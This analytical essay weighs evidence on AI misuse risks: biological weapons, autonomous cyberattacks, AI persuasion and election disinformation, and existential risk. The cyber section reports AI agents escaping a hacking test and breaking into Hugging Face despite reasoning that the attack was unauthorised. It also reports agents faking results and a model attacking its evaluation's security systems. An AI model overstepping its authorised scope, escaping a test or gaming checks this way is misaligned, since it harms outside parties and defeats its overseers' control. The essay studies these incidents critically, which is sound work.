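Using the upper end of the trial's estimate instead of the middle multiplies the extra deaths by about four, while changing the assumed starting risk multiplies them by 100. The assumption that an increase in laboratory success raises the risk of a pandemic in the same proportion is also doubtful, since the forecasters expected a weaker effect.

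The inference needs further premises. For contagious pathogens, two are fairly strong: the possible harm is enormous, and AI has been shown to supply some of the expertise an attacker would need. A third is that precautions are a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent, but this depends on the precaution. A filter that blocks a few dangerous questions restricts little and a company can remove it later, while broad restrictions on biological models would slow research into vaccines and drugs.

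Governments can reasonably pay for some precautions even while it is unclear how much AI helps attackers, because these would be useful regardless. Better detection of new diseases, cleaner indoor air and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses would help against natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents as well as attacks. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would make an attack harder whether or not the attacker had used a chatbot.

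This evidence makes it reasonable to treat contagious biological weapons as one of the priorities for precaution. It doesn't justify ranking them above cyberattacks or any other danger, because a ranking would need estimates of likelihood, and experts' estimates differ by a factor of 200. The case is weaker for chemical weapons, since their harm doesn't spread from one victim to the next and evaluators have studied AI's contribution less. A company can reasonably use the same filters for both, but a government deciding where to spend money should assess them separately.

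## Cyberattacks: the category where evidence changed fastest

Researchers can test a model's hacking ability far more realistically than its ability to help with weapons. They can build a computer network, let the model attack it, and repeat the test when the next model comes out. Evidence about cyberattacks therefore arrives quickly and soon goes out of date. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) stated that AI systems could not yet carry out a cyberattack on their own, but a group of AI agents did so five months later.

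### The evidence in February 2026

Bengio and colleagues reported that one AI system found 77% of the flaws that organisers planted in real software for the AI Cyber Challenge. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, held this competition for programs that find and repair security flaws without human help. Seven teams reached the final, where their programs ran for about 143 hours, according to *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition.

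The 77% figure needs correcting because it is the combined result of all seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), who found 54 of 70 planted flaws, according to the organisers' slides. DARPA later reduced the number of planted flaws to 63 in *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), which raises the combined result to 86%. A flaw counted if any of the seven programs found it, so a single program's share was probably lower. Bengio and colleagues also place the system in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams. That must be a different contest, since the AIxCC final had only seven entrants, all of them programs.

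These mistakes don't undermine the general finding that AI is good at locating flaws, which plenty of other evidence supports. But results varied a lot between tests. One system came in the top 3% of a contest for high-school students and then solved nothing in a professional one.

There was less evidence from real attacks. In November 2025, an AI developer said that an attacker had used its models for 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, while people made the critical decisions. If human effort is what limits attackers, automating that share would let the same people attempt five to ten times as many intrusions, and automating all of it would remove the limit. Bengio and colleagues thought AI wasn't reliable enough to automate the whole attack, because it issued irrelevant commands, lost track of where it was in an attack and failed to recover from simple errors.

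Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a fully autonomous cyberattack in the real world, which seems to have been accurate at the time. Their statement that AI systems "cannot yet" execute one was riskier, because a model that fails a test may pass it with more computing time or better tools. They pointed out this weakness of cyber tests themselves.

### More attacks, or better detection?

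Bengio and colleagues also separate the growth of each threat from AI's likely part in it:

| Threat | Trend between 2024 and 2025 | AI's likely contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and deepfakes | Identity-based attacks up 32% in the first half of 2025 | Very likely |
| Influence operations | Sustained high levels | Likely |
| Theft of data and passwords | Data stolen with ten major families of ransomware up 93%; attempted password theft up 23% | Limited, and probably secondary to other causes |
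| Development of attacks | Attackers exploit newly published flaws faster | Some, but probably secondary to other causes |

The percentages come from companies, which can count only the attacks that somebody notices. Suppose that intruders break into 1,000 firms in each of two years, and that the firms notice 40% of the break-ins in the first year and 60% in the second. Reported attacks rise by half, from 400 to 600, although the number of attacks hasn't changed. AI could cause such a rise by helping firms notice more attacks. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company noticed a break-in to its own systems partly because it uses a language model to sort security alerts.

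Even a real increase may have little to do with AI. Gangs may have recruited more people, or victims may have paid larger ransoms. The traces of an intrusion often don't show whether a person or a model wrote the code. AI developers' reports can also mislead, because developers can't monitor open-weight models. If the most careful criminals switch to those models, developers could report less malicious use while the total grew.

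AI can also have a large effect on who carries out attacks, even when its effect on the totals is limited. Bengio and colleagues note that some of the people who stole data would probably not have launched their attacks without AI.

### From April to September 2026

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, built a simulated company network to test whether models could complete a whole attack. The attack has 32 steps, and the Institute estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the Institute reported that Anthropic's model, announced in April 2026, was the first to complete the attack. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

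A month later, the Institute published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* This version completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. The apparent improvement could be luck, because with only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate from 7% to 65%, and six successes with a rate from 26% to 88%. The newer version also completed an attack on a second network in three of ten attempts, which is stronger evidence of improvement because no model had done so before.

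The simulated networks were easy targets in some respects, because the models started with access, nobody defended the networks, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but could not say whether it would succeed against good defences.

The Institute also tracks the length of the tasks that the best models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take an expert. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but it is unclear by how much, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. The February estimate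 was internal and was not published until May, so Bengio and colleagues could not have cited it.

In July, the United Nations panel based its case study of Mythos mainly on flaws in real software. These included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in a widely used video program, in code that automated tools had already run five million times. The makers of the Firefox browser fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and, with the help of advanced models, 423 in April 2026. This is strong evidence that AI can find flaws, but none of the panel's examples is an attack on a real victim.

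Two months later, OpenAI made a more serious claim about its own model. Its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy it uses to decide on safeguards, has two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human intervention, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working ways to exploit them. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra had reached it, the first OpenAI model to do so.

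Astra got a perfect score on a test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on that test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

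Those are much harder targets than the Institute's undefended networks. But the published examples cover one browser and one operating system, whereas the threshold requires "many", and experts led the tests. OpenAI may have further evidence that would be dangerous to publish. For now, outsiders have to rely on the company's judgment that Astra has crossed the threshold and that its safeguards are good enough for release.

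### An attack with no malicious user

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network and run the attack from start to finish. The company did not know whose system it was and reported the break-in to the police. Four days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that no one had yet been publicly identified as responsible. The next day, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its part in the breach, saying its agents had escaped from a test of how well its models could hack, run with reduced safeguards.

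METR found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents were looking for a way to pass a test. Fortune (2026) reported that an employee who helped write Hugging Face's analysis said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) calls the incident the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack.

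OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' behaviour as dangerous actions "that no human directed". No human chose Hugging Face as the target, but OpenAI had told the agents to break into other software. Some agents reasoned that attacking an outside company was arguably unauthorised, but the attack went ahead anyway. "Malice" seems the wrong word for this, but the incident was also very different from a program crashing.

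The assessments would put the break-in in different places:

| Assessment | Probable classification |
|---|---|
| *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* | Outside its scope, because nobody intended the harm |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident, perhaps with structural causes |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Malfunction |
| UN scientific panel | Loss of control |
| EU code of practice | Cyber offence, loss of control or both |
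| World Economic Forum | Cyber insecurity and adverse outcomes of AI |
| OpenAI's safety policy | Cybersecurity |

The EU's categories fit this incident better, because a risk can be systemic regardless of anyone's intent. But the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so the duties attached to those categories may not have applied.

Classifying an attack by intent is hard while it is happening. Between 16 and 21 July, a careful record-keeper would probably have counted the break-in as malicious use, and would then have had to reclassify it as a malfunction, even though the stolen passwords and rebuilt servers were the same. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, the new element for defenders is the speed and autonomy of the attacker, "human or model".

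It also splits one danger into two smaller ones. A hospital manager estimating the chance of an AI-driven attack needs the total, but a chapter on malicious use would cover only part of it. Nobody knows how big the other part is. METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Because that figure includes faked results, it is not a count of attacks.

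The biggest loss is in the choice of safeguards. When people tried to trick models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such refusals are useful against criminals, but they would not have stopped the agents at Hugging Face, which were not responding to a criminal's request. OpenAI now plans for both routes to harm, including one "in the absence of a malicious user". It gave models the hardest tasks from the test that had gone wrong and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests in which it was told to develop attacks, and Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed this test around an incident it had just studied, so a model could pass it and still misbehave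 in a situation nobody had thought of.

Intent still matters to courts deciding guilt and to anyone predicting what an attacker will do next. An AI agent hunting for test answers, for example, has no obvious reason to switch off a hospital, as an extortionist would. Intent also affects the remedy, since OpenAI blamed a failure of alignment as much as one of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. An assessor could reasonably classify a cyberattack by its method and damage, and add the intent once investigators know it.

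### Attack and defence

Defenders can use hacking ability too, so better AI doesn't automatically favour attackers. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the finalists' programs repaired 43 of the 54 planted flaws they found, in an average of 45 minutes, and each task cost about $152. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the teams continued after the final and had found 83 flaws in important open-source software by March 2026.

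Defenders could gain the most from using powerful models first. If a browser's makers use one to fix old flaws before criminals have anything similar, the criminals will find less to exploit when they catch up. That is the reasoning behind giving selected organisations early access to Mythos and letting a small group test Astra's most advanced hacking abilities before other defenders get them.

But a repair protects only those who have installed it. A hospital may delay an update because it can't risk a scanner failing in the middle of the day, and attackers can study a flaw once it is public. The UN panel found that a model could turn published flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, into reliable attacks. As models get faster at this, a month's delay becomes more dangerous.

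Attackers can also tolerate more errors than defenders. If an AI tool fails nine times out of ten, a criminal can try it on the next victim, but a power company would be reckless to let the same tool rewrite its control software. Bengio and colleagues point out that defenders in critical sectors have no standard way to check the quality of AI tools, which slows them down.

Safeguards can make this worse, as Hugging Face found when the filters on commercial models blocked its investigation. It used an open-weight model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. It concluded that defenders should have their own model ready before they need it, but not that the filters should be removed.

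It is therefore too early to say whether AI helps attackers or defenders more overall. A large software company with early access may already be safer than it was a year ago, while a small hospital with old equipment is probably less safe. The Institute's tests can't settle the question either, because they used undefended networks, though it is now adding active defences.

### Costly or catastrophic

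Most cyberattacks are expensive nuisances. They become catastrophic only if they do serious damage in many places at once, or cut off an essential service or supply for longer than reserves last. A hospital can work on paper for a few days, but a region without electricity or clean water for a month is far worse off, especially if the engineers who could help are dealing with the same problem elsewhere.

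Unlike a pandemic, a cyberattack usually affects machines that people can unplug, repair or replace. It can still spread quickly, because millions of computers may share the same software flaw. The attacker's aim also matters, since an extortionist generally wants the victim to be able to recover after paying, while a state at war may want the damage to last.

Of the assessments discussed here, only OpenAI's policy quantifies severe harm, defining it as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If an attack on one hospital killed 200 people, it would take ten such attacks to cause 2,000 deaths. An attack that cost one company $50 million would have to hit 4,000 companies to cause $200 billion in damage. The harm from the break-in at Hugging Face was far below both thresholds.

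The public bodies are vaguer about when a cyberattack becomes catastrophic. The *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel give no threshold, although the panel warns of "catastrophic outcomes". The EU's code refers to large-scale, sophisticated attacks but doesn't specify how large. The World Economic Forum, whose experts ranked cyber insecurity sixth over a two-year horizon, asks about harm to a "significant proportion" of the world's economy or population.

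OpenAI's damage figure and its Critical level also measure different things. A model can reach the Critical level without having harmed anybody, and a criminal who happened to pick the right target could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage with an old virus and no AI.

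## Disinformation: measured persuasion and disputed effects on elections

The damage from disinformation, or deliberately spread false information, is harder to measure than the damage from a cyberattack. Investigators can count stolen passwords and the servers that need rebuilding, but to measure the effect of a disinformation campaign they would need to know what millions of people believe and what those people would have believed without it. Experts can therefore rank false information second among global risks for the next two years and still disagree about whether AI has made it more damaging.

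Some of the fear of disinformation probably comes from familiarity, since almost all survey respondents have seen a false story spread but hardly any have seen an engineered pathogen. Assessments seldom describe disinformation as a route to mass death, because a false belief kills only when someone acts on it, for instance by refusing a vaccine or joining a mob. Officials usually record the resulting deaths under disease or violence.

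People often conflate four claims about AI and disinformation: that AI can produce convincing falsehoods cheaply, that it changes people's minds, that real campaigns use it, and that it changes election results. Good experimental evidence supports the first two claims. The evidence that real campaigns use AI comes mostly from collected cases, and there is much less evidence that it changes election results.

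### Producing convincing falsehoods

AI-written propaganda is about as persuasive as human-written propaganda. In an experiment with 8,221 people that Bengio and colleagues cite, propaganda from real covert campaigns raised agreement with its message by 23 percentage points, and AI-written propaganda raised it by 21.2. In another study, people who had talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for five minutes mistook its text for a human's 77% of the time. Labels on AI-generated videos help only a little, raising the share of such videos that viewers identified correctly from 10.7% to 21.6%.

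AI makes propaganda cheaper to write, but the savings are limited because getting content in front of people often costs more than making it, as Bengio and colleagues note. A government that used to pay 50 people to write fake posts can now save most of their salaries, but it still needs accounts, followers and advertising. In conversation, however, a language model can argue with thousands of people at a time, while a human propagandist can argue with only a few, so how persuasive its arguments are matters a great deal.

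### What the persuasion experiments measured

The United Nations panel reported in July 2026 that further training can make a model up to 51% more persuasive, that instructions can add another 27%, and that one model shifted opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points. The first two figures come from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which describes three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The models argued for set positions on 707 issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

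Models told to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. The 27% increase is therefore a gain of 2.3 points.

The 51% increase seems to come mainly from small models. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, the first model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the second picked one. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9. The average gain for the leading commercial models was only 0.6 points.

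The two percentages also can't be added together. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, 69% more than the average combination they tested. Among people who initially disagreed with the statement, they estimated 26.5 points. That is the closest figure in these experiments to the panel's 25, for which the panel also cites a second study. But these participants had disagreed with a policy, and "opposition voters" makes it sound as though they had changed their vote.

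The panel also writes that small open models can be trained to match the leading ones, so "virtually anyone" could use AI to influence people at scale. The small model matched a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, but a version from March 2025 did better than both. The training required tens of thousands of conversations, with a record of how much each person's opinion changed. An intelligence service could collect these, but a person acting alone probably couldn't and would need someone else to publish the trained model.

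Giving a model information about the person it was talking to, such as their age, politics and reasons for an opinion, added only 0.4 points to persuasion on average, which gives little support to a common fear about personalized persuasion. Models persuaded more people when they made more checkable claims, but models that made more claims also tended to get more of them wrong. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to pack in information, fact-checking rated 62% of its claims accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

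When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors models make without such instructions look more like a by-product of saying a great deal very fast. This is only mildly reassuring, because listeners didn't penalise the errors.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI matched experts at writing persuasive messages and was at least as persuasive as non-experts more generally. Stronger evidence has since come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared leading models with skilled human persuaders who had a financial incentive to succeed. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

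The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The results for political attitudes, in points on a scale of 100, were:

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
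| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Even then, no individual debater's estimated effect exceeded the AI's average. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to the various groups of humans.

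The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and length. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only tied with the coached debaters. Listeners were poor at noticing falsehoods, and whether they thought a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

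Participants could also give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control group, those who had talked to AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

These effects mostly faded. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 participants in the attitude experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. The effect on a new donation could also no longer be detected after about four and a half months. Still, the remaining 1.9 points is surprisingly durable for a single conversation, and nobody has yet tested what repeated conversations would do.

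Suppose ten million people vote in an election, and a campaign gets 200,000 of its rival's supporters to have one such conversation. Suppose also, generously, that each point they move on the attitude scale makes one in a hundred of them switch sides. If the conversations happen just before the vote, 25,800 people switch, which moves the margin by about half a percentage point. If they happen ten months earlier, 3,800 switch and the margin moves by less than a tenth of a point. The campaign could decide only a very close election, and its rival may be using the same software, which could offset the effect.

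The main difficulty is reaching the 200,000 people. The participants in both sets of experiments were paid, and the 2026 conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Few people will argue about housing policy with a stranger for that long when they have other things to do. A chatbot that people already consult every day would reach them more easily, so the companies that run such chatbots have more potential influence than most propagandists.

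### Use in real campaigns

The UN panel reports that researchers found 82 deepfakes impersonating public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024. Thirty of those countries held elections in that period or planned them for 2024. In one case, callers used a clone of a sitting head of state's voice to tell people not to vote in a primary election. In another, fake audio of an opposition politician circulated shortly before a parliamentary vote.

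The 82 fakes average about two per country. This is certainly an undercount, because researchers can't see most private messages and the figure covers only impersonations of public figures. It also doesn't measure how many people saw or believed the fakes. Eighty fakes that nobody believed would matter less than one convincing recording released the night before a vote, when journalists have no time to check it.

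Covert campaigns also use AI for routine tasks such as advertising. Doppelganger, an influence operation that the US Department of Justice disrupted in September 2024, promoted some of its websites with AI-made advertisements on social media, according to the Atlantic Council (2024), an American think tank. The think tank also says that audiences treated most deepfakes "more like memes than credible evidence". Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and influence operations have since begun to use AI for two-way text conversations with the public, the format that persuaded people in their experiments.

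Bengio and colleagues provide the best evidence that such use is limited. AI companies that investigated influence operations found little sign that people had shared the content widely, and only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was classified as AI-generated. This industry figure is probably too low, because AI-written text that reads like a person's will often escape classification. But even if the true share were 10%, people would still be producing 90% of the misleading content.

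### Effects on election results

Reviewers of the 2024 US election mostly agree that AI did not cause a disaster. The Brennan Center's *Gauging the AI Threat to Free and Fair Elections* says that the worst predictions, such as large-scale AI disinformation and attacks on election infrastructure, did not come true. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, reach a similar conclusion about 2024 overall but warn against mistaking that outcome for stability. Babwah Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, agree that the predicted catastrophe did not happen, but say that limited data, research gaps and poor disclosure of political advertising make firm conclusions difficult.

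"No catastrophe" means only that nobody saw an enormous effect, which is much weaker than a finding that AI changed no votes. A shift of half a point, as in the invented election, would be very hard to detect. A poll would need roughly 38,000 respondents to measure a party's support to within half a point, and it still wouldn't show why the support had changed. The cloned-voice case would be easier to study, because researchers could compare turnout between voters who received the call and similar voters who did not.

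Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election, which the UN panel calls the first annulment in history because of digital interference. The panel says a social media platform reportedly showed test accounts content supporting one candidate several times more often than content supporting a rival. The platform disputed this. The court's decision is still being legally disputed, and the platform's role is only one of several contested factors.

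The Romanian case is therefore weak evidence about deepfakes or chatbots. If the platform did favour one candidate, the cause could have been its recommendation system, coordinated accounts that exploited that system, or real enthusiasm among users, none of which requires a language model. The case does show that suspected interference can do damage even if it changed few votes, because the annulment cancelled every vote, including those of people who had never opened the app.

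The two main scientific assessments describe AI-enabled influence differently. Bengio and colleagues call real-world use of AI to influence people "documented but not yet widespread", and say there is little systematic evidence that AI-generated content works better than human-made content. In one section, the UN panel reports documented cases of elections "heavily influenced" by deepfakes of candidates. In a later section, it says that some experts attribute recent cases to AI-enabled interference while others dispute this, and that the cases "may point to a recurring pattern".

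The later passage fits the evidence better. "Heavily influenced" is a causal claim, so it needs an estimate of how people would have voted without the deepfakes. The panel cites the Brennan Center's article for it, but the article says near the top that AI "didn't disrupt the 2024 election". That line is about the United States, so the panel may have been thinking of other countries. The panel wrote the report quickly, which might explain why it kept both passages. Readers who see only the earlier one will get a much stronger claim than the panel makes when it discusses actual elections.

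Whether AI fights or fuels election disinformation was still an open question before the American midterm elections of November 2026. *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) covers a new Brennan Center brief on the question and includes an interview with one of its authors. Millions of people now ask chatbots about elections, and the answers could correct falsehoods they encountered elsewhere or add to them, depending on how accurate the chatbot is.

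### The liar's dividend

Deepfakes can also help people who never make one, by making it easier to dismiss a genuine recording. This can happen even when voters reason correctly. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 50% chance that a minister takes bribes. If he does, there is a 10% chance that a genuine video of it will surface. Whether or not he does, there is a 0.1% chance that someone will circulate a fake. If the voter then sees a video, she should be 99% sure that the minister is guilty. If fakes become easier to make and the chance of one rises to 5%, the same video should leave her only 74% sure.

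The liar's dividend shrinks when there is other evidence. Bank records, witnesses and a second camera angle make it harder to dismiss a recording. Camera makers can also build in digital signatures that help show where a file came from, though skilled attackers can sometimes remove or imitate these. The minister's supporters might also have believed his denial before deepfakes existed. The UN panel defines the liar's dividend but doesn't name anyone who has escaped punishment because of it, so its size in practice is unclear.

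The liar's dividend, which assumes that people will doubt true claims, is in some tension with the persuasion experiments, which found people accepting false ones. The same person can do both, for example by trusting a patient, well-informed chatbot and refusing to believe a genuine video of a politician she likes. "Be more sceptical" is therefore poor general advice, because it would protect her from the chatbot but also make the minister's denial more convincing.

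### Does lost trust make other crises worse?

The most ambitious argument about disinformation is that it makes other dangers worse. On this view, AI fills public debate with falsehoods, people stop trusting any source, and a society that can't agree on facts can't respond to a pandemic, a war or a dangerous AI system. The UN panel comes close to this argument when it says that the three effects on information it describes "corrode the shared reality" that social cohesion and democratic debate require. Some steps in the argument have more support than others.

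AI can clearly add to the supply of falsehoods, although people apparently still make most of them. It is less certain that this lowers trust in general. The Brennan Center says misuse of AI is already eroding trust in elections, while Bengio and colleagues write only that manipulative content "could" erode trust in information systems. Trust also falls because of scandals, partisan media and government lies, so AI's share would be hard to isolate.

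AI can also weaken false beliefs. In a study of 2,190 people, a short conversation with a chatbot reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by 16.5 points, and the effect persisted two months later. A health ministry could use the same technique to counter rumours during an epidemic, but the outcome might depend on whether people were willing to talk to the ministry's chatbot or to whoever was spreading the rumours.

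Whether low trust makes a response fail depends on the crisis. Engineers can restore a power grid even if the public distrusts them, but controlling an epidemic may require most people to change what they do. Suppose each infected person would infect three others, and a precaution fully protects everyone who takes it. If 70% of people take it, each case leads to an average of 0.9 new ones and the outbreak shrinks. If a rumour cuts that share to 60%, each case leads to 1.2 and the outbreak grows. Starting from 100 cases, the tenth round of infection would produce about 35 new cases at 70% and about 620 at 60%.

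This example is deliberately set close to the tipping point. If 95% of people took the precaution, the outbreak would still shrink despite the same rumour, and if only 30% did, it would grow even without the rumour. Disinformation can therefore multiply the harm from another crisis enormously in some conditions and barely at all in others. The persuasion experiments are of little help here because they measured policy opinions and small donations, and someone whose opinion shifts by ten points on a slider may still get vaccinated when the neighbours start falling ill.

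## Does malicious use belong with existential risk?

A rumour that keeps people from getting vaccinated could add millions of deaths to an epidemic. That would be a catastrophe, but it would be existential only if humanity died out or never recovered. Most official warnings about malicious use describe it as a catastrophic risk but not as an existential one.

### Five premises

The argument that malicious use is an existential risk needs five premises:

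1. AI lowers the skill needed to cause mass harm.
2. Somebody wants to cause such harm and tries.
3. The harm can reach global scale.
4. Defences fail to stop or contain it.
5. Humanity does not recover.

The first four premises are enough for a catastrophe. If a sect uses a model to make a contagious pathogen, releases it, and health services can't contain it, millions of people may die. But the survivors might still rebuild, so the existential claim also requires the fifth premise, and evidence for the other four barely supports it. A laboratory trial with novices is relevant to the first premise, and past outbreaks are relevant to the third and fourth, but neither shows how the survivors would be living a century later.

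The fifth premise also makes the second harder to satisfy. A terrorist who wants to kill millions of enemies normally wants his own side to survive, while someone who aims at extinction must want everyone to die, including his own side. Such people may exist, but they must be much rarer than people willing to commit mass murder.

If the chance that the first four premises all come true is one in 1,000 each year, and one in 1,000 of the resulting catastrophes is permanent, the existential risk is one in a million a year. If one in ten is permanent, the risk is one in 10,000 a year. No modern global civilisation has collapsed, so no historical record shows which figure is closer to the truth.

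A government that would pay to prevent 80 million deaths can start screening orders for synthetic DNA without deciding whether the fifth premise is true. The premise matters more when people rank dangers, because those who give great weight to future generations could rank a tiny chance of extinction above a much likelier disaster that humanity would survive.

### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom made the best-known general case for the first four premises in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn, and asks whether the urn contains a black ball, an invention that devastates the civilisation that makes it. In his main thought experiment, "easy nukes", individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction.

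Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely" unless society leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't police people closely enough to prevent every devastating act, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

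The risk depends heavily on how many people are able to act. If 1,000 members of this group had the means, and each had a 1% chance of trying in a given year, the chance that at least one would try would be over 99.99%. Halving their number would reduce it only to about 99.3%. With ten such people, the chance would be about 10%, and halving their number would cut it to about 5%. Ordinary police work is therefore useful when few people have the ability, but nearly useless when many do. The evidence on uplift so far doesn't suggest that AI has brought the world close to having that many capable people.

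Even if the hypothesis is true, it doesn't establish the fifth premise, because a devastated civilisation can recover. In Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*, Bostrom and van der Merwe call the hypothesis an open question, though they think it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts a related claim, that small groups are becoming able to do more and more damage. In a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, computer hacking or financial crashes. He also worries that reasoning from very unlikely, extreme cases leads to bad policy. The missing data are a good reason to doubt a steady trend, but they are weaker evidence against what Bostrom calls a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the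 civilisation that invents it, because by definition nobody has invented one yet. This makes Bostrom's hypothesis hard to refute, and so a weaker guide to policy.

Bostrom thinks that stabilising a vulnerable world would require much stronger preventive policing and global governance. This suggests a second route from malicious use to existential catastrophe, in which a government uses AI surveillance to make its rule permanent. This route would not require a pathogen or mass death. Making the rule permanent would be difficult, though, because AI would have to indefinitely prevent the wars, coups, economic failures and quarrels over succession that have ended other dictatorships.

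### RAND's search for a route to extinction

Engineered pandemics are the usual example of a malicious act that humanity might not survive, and the philosopher Toby Ord includes them among the existential risks in *The Precipice* (2020). *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the research organisation RAND, examines whether AI could kill everyone with pathogens, nuclear weapons or geoengineering that heats the planet.

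Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of three began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, not the collapse of society. The table combines his account with the report's conclusions, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

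| Route | RAND's finding |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction; even launching all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads would probably leave survivors |
| Pathogens | The team could not determine whether extinction was likely, and could not rule it out |
| Geoengineering | A true extinction threat, but it is unclear how AI would be instrumental |

Extinction is a very demanding standard. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. In a world of 8 billion people, a disease that spared only one person in a million would leave 8,000, though survivors scattered over every continent might never find one another. But some communities would isolate themselves, and Vermeer calls the difficulty of reaching them the key limitation on the pathogen scenario.

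RAND found that an AI system could cause extinction only if it had that aim, controlled the necessary physical systems, could persuade people to help while hiding its plans, and could keep working without human maintainers.

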